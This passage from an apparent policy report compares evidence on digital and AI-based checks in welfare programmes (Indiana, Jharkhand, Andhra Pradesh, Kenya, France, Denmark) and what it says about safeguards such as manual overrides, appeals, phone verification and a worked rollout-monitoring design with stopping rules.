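Wu and Meyer's explanation for Indiana helps reconcile these findings, because hurdles there seem to have deterred people with milder needs mostly when they applied, and people who couldn't cope with the process mostly at renewal. They also cite another experiment, by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, in which the difficulty of applying for SNAP improved targeting among new applicants.

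Screening therefore seems most likely to work when the hurdle is small, takes time rather than mental effort, applies to new applicants, and comes before a test that well-off people expect to fail. Judging by the disability results, though, hard forms may deter the wrong people even among new applicants if those applicants are ill.

A hurdle may not be worth its cost even if it mostly deters people who need the benefit less. Unrath studied a quarterly report that SNAP recipients had to file and concluded that checking the reports was so expensive that abolishing the requirement improved overall welfare, even if it had mostly deterred higher earners.

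The screening argument can therefore justify little of the harm in these eight cases. Most of the measured losses fell on people who already had a benefit, and in Jharkhand the households that lost most were poorer than average.

### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Machine learning was central to only three of the eight cases, namely face matching, Kenya's health charge and Social Security's phone agent. Along with Sweden, these three have the weakest evidence on what people lost. The best estimates come from cases involving fingerprint scanners, call centres, a reporting website and a shortage of banknotes, so applying them to AI services requires some care.

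Cash and fingerprint failures are obvious at the counter. When a woman's print doesn't match, both she and the dealer know she has been rejected. But a wrong prediction may look like an ordinary bill. Kenyans criticised their premiums as unaffordable or incomprehensible from the start, according to The Elephant's *Hiding behind AI* (2026), but reporters needed months to show why the model overcharged poor households. Richer people whose bills were too low had no reason to complain. If an agency uses a model to choose whom to invite to apply, the people it wrongly leaves out may never know there was anything to appeal.

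Complaints and visible breakdowns prompted many of the corrections in the table, so an agency would have to look for errors that people can't see.

AI can also remove steps. Most of the measured harm came from asking people for something extra, such as a scan, a fax or a monthly report, so the cases are poor evidence about a system that finds eligible people in existing records or fills in most of a form for them. Automatic Medicaid renewal reduced paperwork and coverage losses without machine learning, and a good model might do the same for people whose records are too messy for fixed rules.

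*Complexity, errors, and administrative burdens*, a study of US unemployment insurance, found that automation improved accuracy in simpler programmes but could increase errors in more complex ones. The study covers automation in general, and a capable language model might handle complicated rules better. Better models should also match old photographs more accurately. But a better model alone would not fix Kenya's charge, because the questionnaire captures too little about income.

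An agency can correct a model centrally. In February 2026, one app update let Anganwadi workers across India register women with other documents, whereas retraining 1.4 million workers would have taken far longer. A model's mistakes spread just as easily. If Kenya's model gives too much weight to owning a radio, it raises the estimate for every household with a radio. Someone wrongly refused by one clerk may succeed with the next, because clerks make different mistakes, but a shared model will usually give her the same answer at every office.

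A central correction can also make things worse, as the consultants' proposed fixes did in the reporters' replica of Kenya's model.

### Disagreements, and the choice of cases

The cases differ in who suffered most. Needier households did at renewal in Indiana and in Jharkhand's ration shops. But after India withdrew its banknotes, spending among households without bank accounts fell further in the wealthiest quarter than in the poorest. Weak signals made no measurable difference to the fingerprint checks, yet three-quarters of the Anganwadi workers in Decode's survey complained of frequent network failures during face checks.

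Some results are encouraging. Researchers found no evidence that biometric smartcards excluded people in Andhra Pradesh, and most Swedes are content to pay by card and phone. In Kenya, *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem* records exclusion errors and mistrust, but also cites reports from some counties that more people were using health services.

These eight cases also exaggerate how often digital transitions go wrong, because most are known for their problems. Wu and Meyer report that by 2016 every US state offered online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for SNAP, up from ten states in 2002. Indiana attracted attention because its system failed so badly that the state stopped the rollout halfway, which also gave researchers unautomated counties for comparison. Other states may have managed the change well, or lost people too gradually for anyone to notice.

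The selection also favours sudden harm, since a cut-off date and a sharp drop are much easier to study than a slow decline like Sweden's. This bias doesn't invalidate the estimates for Jharkhand or Indiana, but nobody can use them to work out what share of such transitions exclude people. To estimate that share, researchers would need to list transitions before knowing their outcomes, and then follow them all.

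## Which safeguards worked

Governments have offered many safeguards to people whom a digital check might exclude, but researchers have tested few of them. The best evidence comes from comparing people who had a safeguard with similar people who did not, as the evaluation of automatic Medicaid renewal did. Seeing a safeguard in use without such a comparison is weaker evidence, and a promise in a law or a ministry's notice is weaker still, because front-line staff may never act on it.

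### Andhra Pradesh's Smartcards

The southern Indian state of Andhra Pradesh introduced biometric Smartcards for two programmes. One guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. The other paid small monthly pensions, mainly to poor people who were old, widowed or disabled.

Workers used to collect their wages at a post office, often far from home. Many gave their passbooks to the official who ran the worksite, and he withdrew their wages for them. If a worker had earned 100 rupees, the official might report 150 to the government and hand over only 90, keeping 60 for himself.

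The worker put her Smartcard into a machine, which scanned one of her ten fingers, chosen at random, and compared the print with the record on the card. An agent who lived in the village then paid her in cash. The state wanted these agents to be women with a secondary education who were not related to village officials, though it could not always find them.

A village switched to the new system once 40% of a programme's beneficiaries there had enrolled. From then on the agent paid everyone, with or without a card. People without a card acknowledged payment on a paper list. The agent could also pay cardholders manually when the machine broke or their fingerprints did not match. Jharkhand's ration dealers had no such manual override.

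The Smartcard project began in 2006, but in 8 of the state's 23 districts the banks responsible had made little progress by late 2009. The state brought in banks that had already set up the system elsewhere. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, used this restart to choose by lottery which 112 sub-districts would get Smartcards first and which 45 would get them more than two years later. In 2012 they surveyed about 8,100 households and compared the answers with official payment records.

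| Outcome | Areas still waiting | Effect of Smartcards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay between work and wages | 34 days | 6–10 days shorter |
| Time spent collecting a wage payment | 112 minutes | 22 minutes less |
| Household's weekly earnings from the jobs programme | 146 rupees | 35 rupees more |
| Share of wage spending lost to leakage | 30.7% | 12.7 points lower |
| Share of pension spending lost to leakage | 6% | 2.8 points lower |
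| Households that got work during the study period | 42% | 7 points higher |

Wages also arrived more predictably, though still later than the 14 days the law allows. The estimated fall in wage leakage is uncertain. Many households had several job cards, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the fall was no longer statistically significant at the usual level. The rise in earnings is firmer evidence, because official spending did not change.

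Access to work probably improved because officials found it harder to claim wages in the names of real people who had done no work. Once an official needed the worker's fingerprint to collect the money, it apparently made more sense to give her a job. The share of job cards with recorded payments but no money received fell from 26% to about 18%. Pension enrolment did not change.

The researchers also checked whether the averages concealed losses. They ranked households from worst to best on each main outcome, and households in the Smartcard areas did at least as well as those at the same rank in the comparison areas. This makes widespread exclusion unlikely, but it does not prove that nobody lost out. Suppose one household's wages fall from 100 rupees to nothing while another's rise from nothing to 150. The ranked results go from 0 and 100 to 0 and 150, which looks like an improvement even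 though one household has lost all its wages.

Among people who had enrolled, 90% of workers and 93% of pensioners preferred the new system, but 60% of the workers were afraid that the reader would fail when they went to collect their money.

At the time of the survey, only about half of payments in the Smartcard areas went to people with cards. In villages that had switched, collecting wages took about 33 minutes less, with or without a card. Leakage fell only among people with cards. Cards were not assigned to individuals by lottery, so the comparison between people with and without them is only suggestive. But the results are consistent with local agents making payment faster, fingerprint checks reducing theft, and the manual route working well for those who needed it.

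That route also made fraud possible. About 11% of the households on the job-card records did not exist or had moved away permanently, and Smartcards did not significantly reduce that share. Even so, for the jobs programme, the system cost the government about $4 million and cut leakage by an estimated $38.5 million a year. The recovered money went to workers, so the government did not save any.

Andhra Pradesh later used Aadhaar checks in its ration shops and let village revenue officers confirm a transaction when the technology failed. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, a survey in Krishna, the state's richest district, found that 2% of beneficiaries had still been unable to get rations because of a technical failure, although officials reportedly resolved these problems quickly. During the change, 5% of pensions also stopped temporarily. These figures have no comparison group, but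 they suggest that some people will have trouble even with a generous override.

### Why the results differed from Jharkhand's

The two states' fingerprint systems differed in almost everything except the fingerprints.

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | Wages and pensions in cash | Subsidised food |
| Rollout | Gradual, over 3–5 years | Over 90% complete within six months |
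| People who could not use the system | Paid from a paper list | No workable manual route |
| Who served them | New local agents | The existing ration dealers |
| Main aim | Better service | Lower spending |

Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the aims. They doubt that the technology explains them, because shops in Jharkhand that checked fingerprints online did no worse than those that worked offline. Jharkhand's government was also capable of installing the machines, since it did so faster than Andhra Pradesh's.

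Administrative skill may still have mattered. VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* notes that Andhra Pradesh has a more capable administration than many other Indian states and put a lot of political effort into the project. Other states may find that hard to copy.

The agents' incentives differed too. Andhra Pradesh's banks and their contractors earned a 2% commission on every payment in a village that had switched, including payments to people without cards. A ration dealer in Jharkhand could sell any grain he did not hand out, so he might have abused a manual override by recording sales to customers who never came.

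The override probably helped, but two studies cannot show how much, because each measured the effect of several changes together. If Jharkhand had copied only the override, some people with worn fingerprints would surely have got their grain, but dealers could still have kept part of it. A state without an override could measure its effect by adding one in a randomly chosen half of its shops and comparing how many entitled people go without food in each half.

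### Legal rights to another route

Denmark has required residents to receive official mail digitally since 2014, but they can apply to their municipality for an exemption. Accepted reasons include disability, language difficulties and having no computer at home. Roughly 5% of people aged 15 and over are exempt and get paper letters. Danish officials estimated in 2021 that about a fifth of adults had difficulty with digital services, so the exemption covers only a minority of them. Some of the others manage with help from relatives. Even people who get paper letters may have to go online to act on them.

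France's courts have gone further and required a physical alternative. In 2021 the government began making foreign students, and then some skilled workers, apply for residence permits through a website called ANEF, which now covers most types of permit. An applicant who cannot get through the website may lose the right to work or stay in the country.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2022), ruled that the government may make an online procedure compulsory only if people still have normal access to the service and can exercise their rights. For residence permits, the government had to help people who had trouble with the website and offer another way to apply to anyone who still could not apply online because of how the site was designed or worked. The 2021 decree provided no such alternative, so the court annulled it in that respect.

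Even the help came late. Students had to use the website from 1 May 2021, but the ministry did not set out how it would help them until August and did not plan to have everything in place until November.

The ruling was slow to take effect. The government took ten months to amend the decree, according to LDH's *Dématérialisation des demandes de titre de séjour* (2023), a statement by groups that had brought the case. In April 2023, the groups said that the amendment still had no effect because the ministry had not issued the detailed rules, and that prefectures, the local offices that handle permits, were not meeting their obligations. The ministry issued the rules that August, 14 months after the judgment. These let people apply in person only after they have tried the official help service.

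France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, remained critical. In the title of its 2024 report, *L’Administration numérique pour les étrangers en France (ANEF)*, it blames the online system for "massive" violations of users' rights. In its 2026 survey of prefectures, *Dégradation des délais d’instruction des titres de séjour*, it again describes access to the alternative to the online system as difficult.

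A member of parliament told the Assemblée nationale that 28% of the complaints the ombudsman received in 2023 were about the rights of foreign nationals, up from 10% in 2019 and 2020. Slow decisions at the prefectures also caused complaints, so the website cannot account for all of the increase.

The Conseil d'État (2026) ruled against the government again in May. Applicants could not report a change of address or add new documents unless an official asked. Some could not renew a permit because an official had forgotten to record handing over the previous one. The website also blocked anyone with a pending application from applying on other grounds. If the pending application failed, the person could receive an order to leave France before anyone had considered the other grounds.

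The same ruling covered a safeguard meant to protect people's rights while they wait for a permit renewal. If a permit is about to expire and the holder has applied correctly and on time, the prefecture must issue a temporary certificate without being asked. In many cases, prefectures issued the certificate late or not at all, and people temporarily lost proof of their right to stay. Some benefit offices also refused the certificates because the regulations did not list them as valid documents. When the court asked for figures on late certificates, the minister provided none.

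Shortly before the hearing, the government promised the equivalent of 500 more full-time staff, an increase of 20%, and said it would soon renew the certificates automatically. The court still ordered it to fix the problems. According to *Public services*, the Conseil d'État's summary of the ruling, the government had six months, until early November 2026, to make most of the changes. It is not yet clear whether it met that deadline.

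Offering an alternative to a website can also weaken the pressure to repair it. The judges declined to order repairs for several other reported faults, partly because they thought applicants could use the help service or apply in person. That reasoning is much less convincing if applicants find it hard to get an appointment.

In 2018 India's Supreme Court recognised that compulsory Aadhaar checks could exclude people and that the checks needed a fallback. But Muralidharan and colleagues write that fallbacks do not always exist and can be hard to use, as a password sent by text message was for ration cardholders without phones.

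In April 2025, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India* on disabled people who could not complete the digital identity checks used by banks and phone companies. Some checks require customers to blink at a camera, which some acid attack survivors cannot do. The judges ordered companies and regulators to accept other proof that a live person is present. They also required an officer with the power to override the machine to review rejected applications. This is a strong safeguard on paper, but there appears to be no published count of how many people have used it. The case mainly concerned private services, so the ruling may not help a mother when facial recognition fails to match her at a food centre.

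A government notice of 14 October 2026 deals with welfare more directly. According to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026), the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment told officials to check other documents immediately when a biometric check fails, and not to refuse anyone merely because of a machine error. People without an Aadhaar number can enrol with documents such as a voter card, ration card, driving licence or bank passbook. The notice is less than two months old, so it is only a promise so far. It probably applies only to that ministry's own schemes, while other ministries run the ration shops and the Anganwadi centres.

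### What the other safeguards cost

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone calls to check delivery | Tested in a trial | Callers' time |
| Paid local helpers | Tested as part of Smartcards | Wages or commission |
| Gradual rollout | Seen in use, with mixed results | Delayed benefits from the reform |
| Keeping people enrolled until a human has checked | Seen in use, often poorly applied | Payments to ineligible people |
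| Appeals with reasons | Mostly promised | Staff time, easier cheating |
| Publishing counts of people refused | Mostly promised | Record-keeping, political embarrassment |

Gradual rollout helps only if officials wait for the results before expanding. Indiana kept adding counties after food-aid enrolment had fallen in the first ones. Delaying a good reform also has a cost. At Andhra Pradesh's estimated rate, each year without Smartcards cost workers in the eight study districts about $38.5 million in stolen wages.

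Paid helpers can be cheap. Andhra Pradesh's 2% commission came to 20 rupees on a wage payment of 1,000 rupees, to be shared between the bank and its contractor. But local officials sometimes tried to influence who was hired as a helper, and a helper who depends on those officials may be unwilling to report theft.

Keeping someone enrolled during a check costs money when the person turns out to be ineligible. In the researchers' sample of cancelled ration cards in Jharkhand, 26 were fake and 187 were real. If the state had spent two months visiting everyone before cancelling any cards, it would have sent about 31,000 rupees' worth of food to the fake cards, at the average value of a ration, while the real households would have kept about 223,000 rupees' worth. Some of those households may not have been poor enough to qualify, and the visits would have cost something, but immediate cancellation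 would have made sense only if many more of the cards had been fake.

Muralidharan and colleagues recommend that India delete a ration card only after an official has visited the household and the records show no use for at least 12 months in a row. India's current rule temporarily disables a card after six months without use.

An appeal does little for people who do not know what went wrong, like Florence Atieno in Kenya and many claimants in Indiana. Giving people reasons could plausibly help, but the benefit is unmeasured because none of the eight cases includes a comparison between people who received reasons and people who did not.

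Giving reasons can also make cheating easier. If Kenya told a farmer that his radio had raised his premium, his neighbours might hide their radios. A reasonable compromise would be to show each household the answers on file and the income the model predicted, and let a person replace that estimate with better evidence, such as sales receipts. Reviewing many appeals would be expensive, but if many of them are valid, the government should not use the model to set charges.

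Counting the people refused costs little if the system already records each attempt, but staff may not record someone they have turned away. Phone calls to beneficiaries can catch some of these omissions. Muralidharan and colleagues tested such calls in the Indian state of Telangana. Officials in randomly chosen areas knew that callers would ask farmers whether a payment had arrived, and the number of farmers there who did not receive it fell by about 8%.

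Calls also help governments judge complaints, which they can otherwise give too much or too little weight. Andhra Pradesh's leaders nearly scrapped the Smartcards because local officials, some of whom were losing illicit income, kept reporting malfunctions. In Jharkhand, many officials dismissed genuine reports of exclusion as activists' exaggerations.

### The case for closing old channels

The old way of paying people may be worse than the new one. Andhra Pradesh stopped paying wages through the post office when a village switched to the new system, and even people without cards were then paid faster. Continuing to pay through post offices would have preserved the delays and let officials keep collecting other people's wages.

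Running two channels also lets fraud move to the one with weaker checks. If only genuine workers enrol for a biometric card, nearly all the fake claims will go through the manual route, and the new system will save little until that route closes. The effect was less extreme in Andhra Pradesh, where leakage appears to have fallen substantially with only half of payments on cards, although most of the ghost households remained.

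The expense of keeping an old channel open can be hard to justify once few people use it. Suppose a separate network of offices costs $2 million a month and serves 20,000 people who cannot use the digital service, or $100 a month per person. If only 5,000 people use it, the cost rises to $400 each, which might be several times the benefit they receive. The government could help those people more by spending the money another way.

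These are good reasons to close a duplicate system but weaker reasons to abolish manual service. Andhra Pradesh's agents served people with and without cards at the same place, so the state did not need a second network. Extra checks on manual payments can limit fraud, and several programmes can share a counter. Closing an old channel is therefore easiest to defend when the new one includes a manual route that staff already use.

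### A worked design

Suppose a government pays $50 a month to a million people and wants them all to pass an AI face check. About a quarter are due a payment each week. Using the invented figures below, the government could find out within weeks whether the check was excluding people.

Before launch, the agency should have all of these in place:

- Test results for the face check on a random sample of real recipients, including people with old photographs, disabilities and cheap phones.
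- A manual override at every payment point, with other documents or a trusted local witness as proof of identity, and no loss of funds for the worker who uses it.
- Enough paid helpers to enrol people at home if they cannot travel.
- A rule that nobody leaves the list until a person has contacted them and checked the case.
- A survey of how many entitled people already go without their money.
- A lottery that sends half of at least 200 sub-districts into the new system first, with the rest waiting six months.

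The agency should then count people each week, not just checks, and break the results down by age, disability and area.

| Weekly count | What an increase could mean |
| --- | --- |
| Due a payment but did not come | People have given up or never heard about the change |
| Passed only after a repeat visit | Higher travel and time costs |
| Paid manually, with the reason | A faulty check, or fraud through the override |
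| Left without money | Direct exclusion |
| Failed in two or more months | Lasting problems that another attempt will not solve |
| Waiting more than two weeks for a decision | Too few staff |

These records will miss anyone a worker turns away without making an entry, so each week callers should ask 2,000 randomly chosen people in the early areas, and 2,000 in the waiting areas, whether they received the payment due the week before. Staff should visit a smaller sample of people who have no phone or do not answer.

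If 5% of people normally go without, chance alone could produce a gap of about 1.4 percentage points between the two groups in a single week. Over four weeks, with 8,000 people in each group, the margin falls to about 0.7 points. The agency could then use two stopping rules:

- If the share going without is more than 1 point higher in the early areas over four weeks, stop the rollout and make the face check optional there.
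- If the gap exceeds 3 points in any one week, do the same immediately.

A gap of 1 point would mean that about 5,000 of the 500,000 people in the early areas had lost a payment because of the change. If the face check did no harm, the four-week rule would give a false alarm about once in 500 tests. It would almost always detect a true gap of 2 points, but would detect a gap of exactly 1 point only about half the time. Differences between areas would add to the uncertainty, so the agency should subtract any gap that existed before the launch and account for how people are grouped within sub-districts.

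An average could still hide severe harm to a small group. If disabled people are 2% of recipients, only about 40 of the 2,000 people called each week would be disabled. In each set of areas, the agency should call another 500 people from every group at high risk, such as disabled people, those over 70 and those without their own phone. Helpers could reach people without a phone through a neighbour or a visit. With samples this large, a four-week limit of 2 points for each group would give about the same rate of false alarms. The calls would total 7,000 a week and, at $2 each, cost $14,000, or about 0.1% of the benefits paid.

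After a halt, the agency should use the existing list to pay everyone still owed money, and find the cause before starting again. It should also try to visit a random sample of people recorded as having received manual payments. If many of them do not exist, the agency could require a second signature for manual payments instead of ending them.

Phone calls would not be enough if the AI also predicted income, because people may not know that its estimate is wrong. The agency would need to measure the true incomes of about 1,000 randomly chosen households before launch and again every few months. It could refuse to let the model set charges if it would overcharge the poorest fifth by more than 10% on average, a test Kenya's model would probably have failed.
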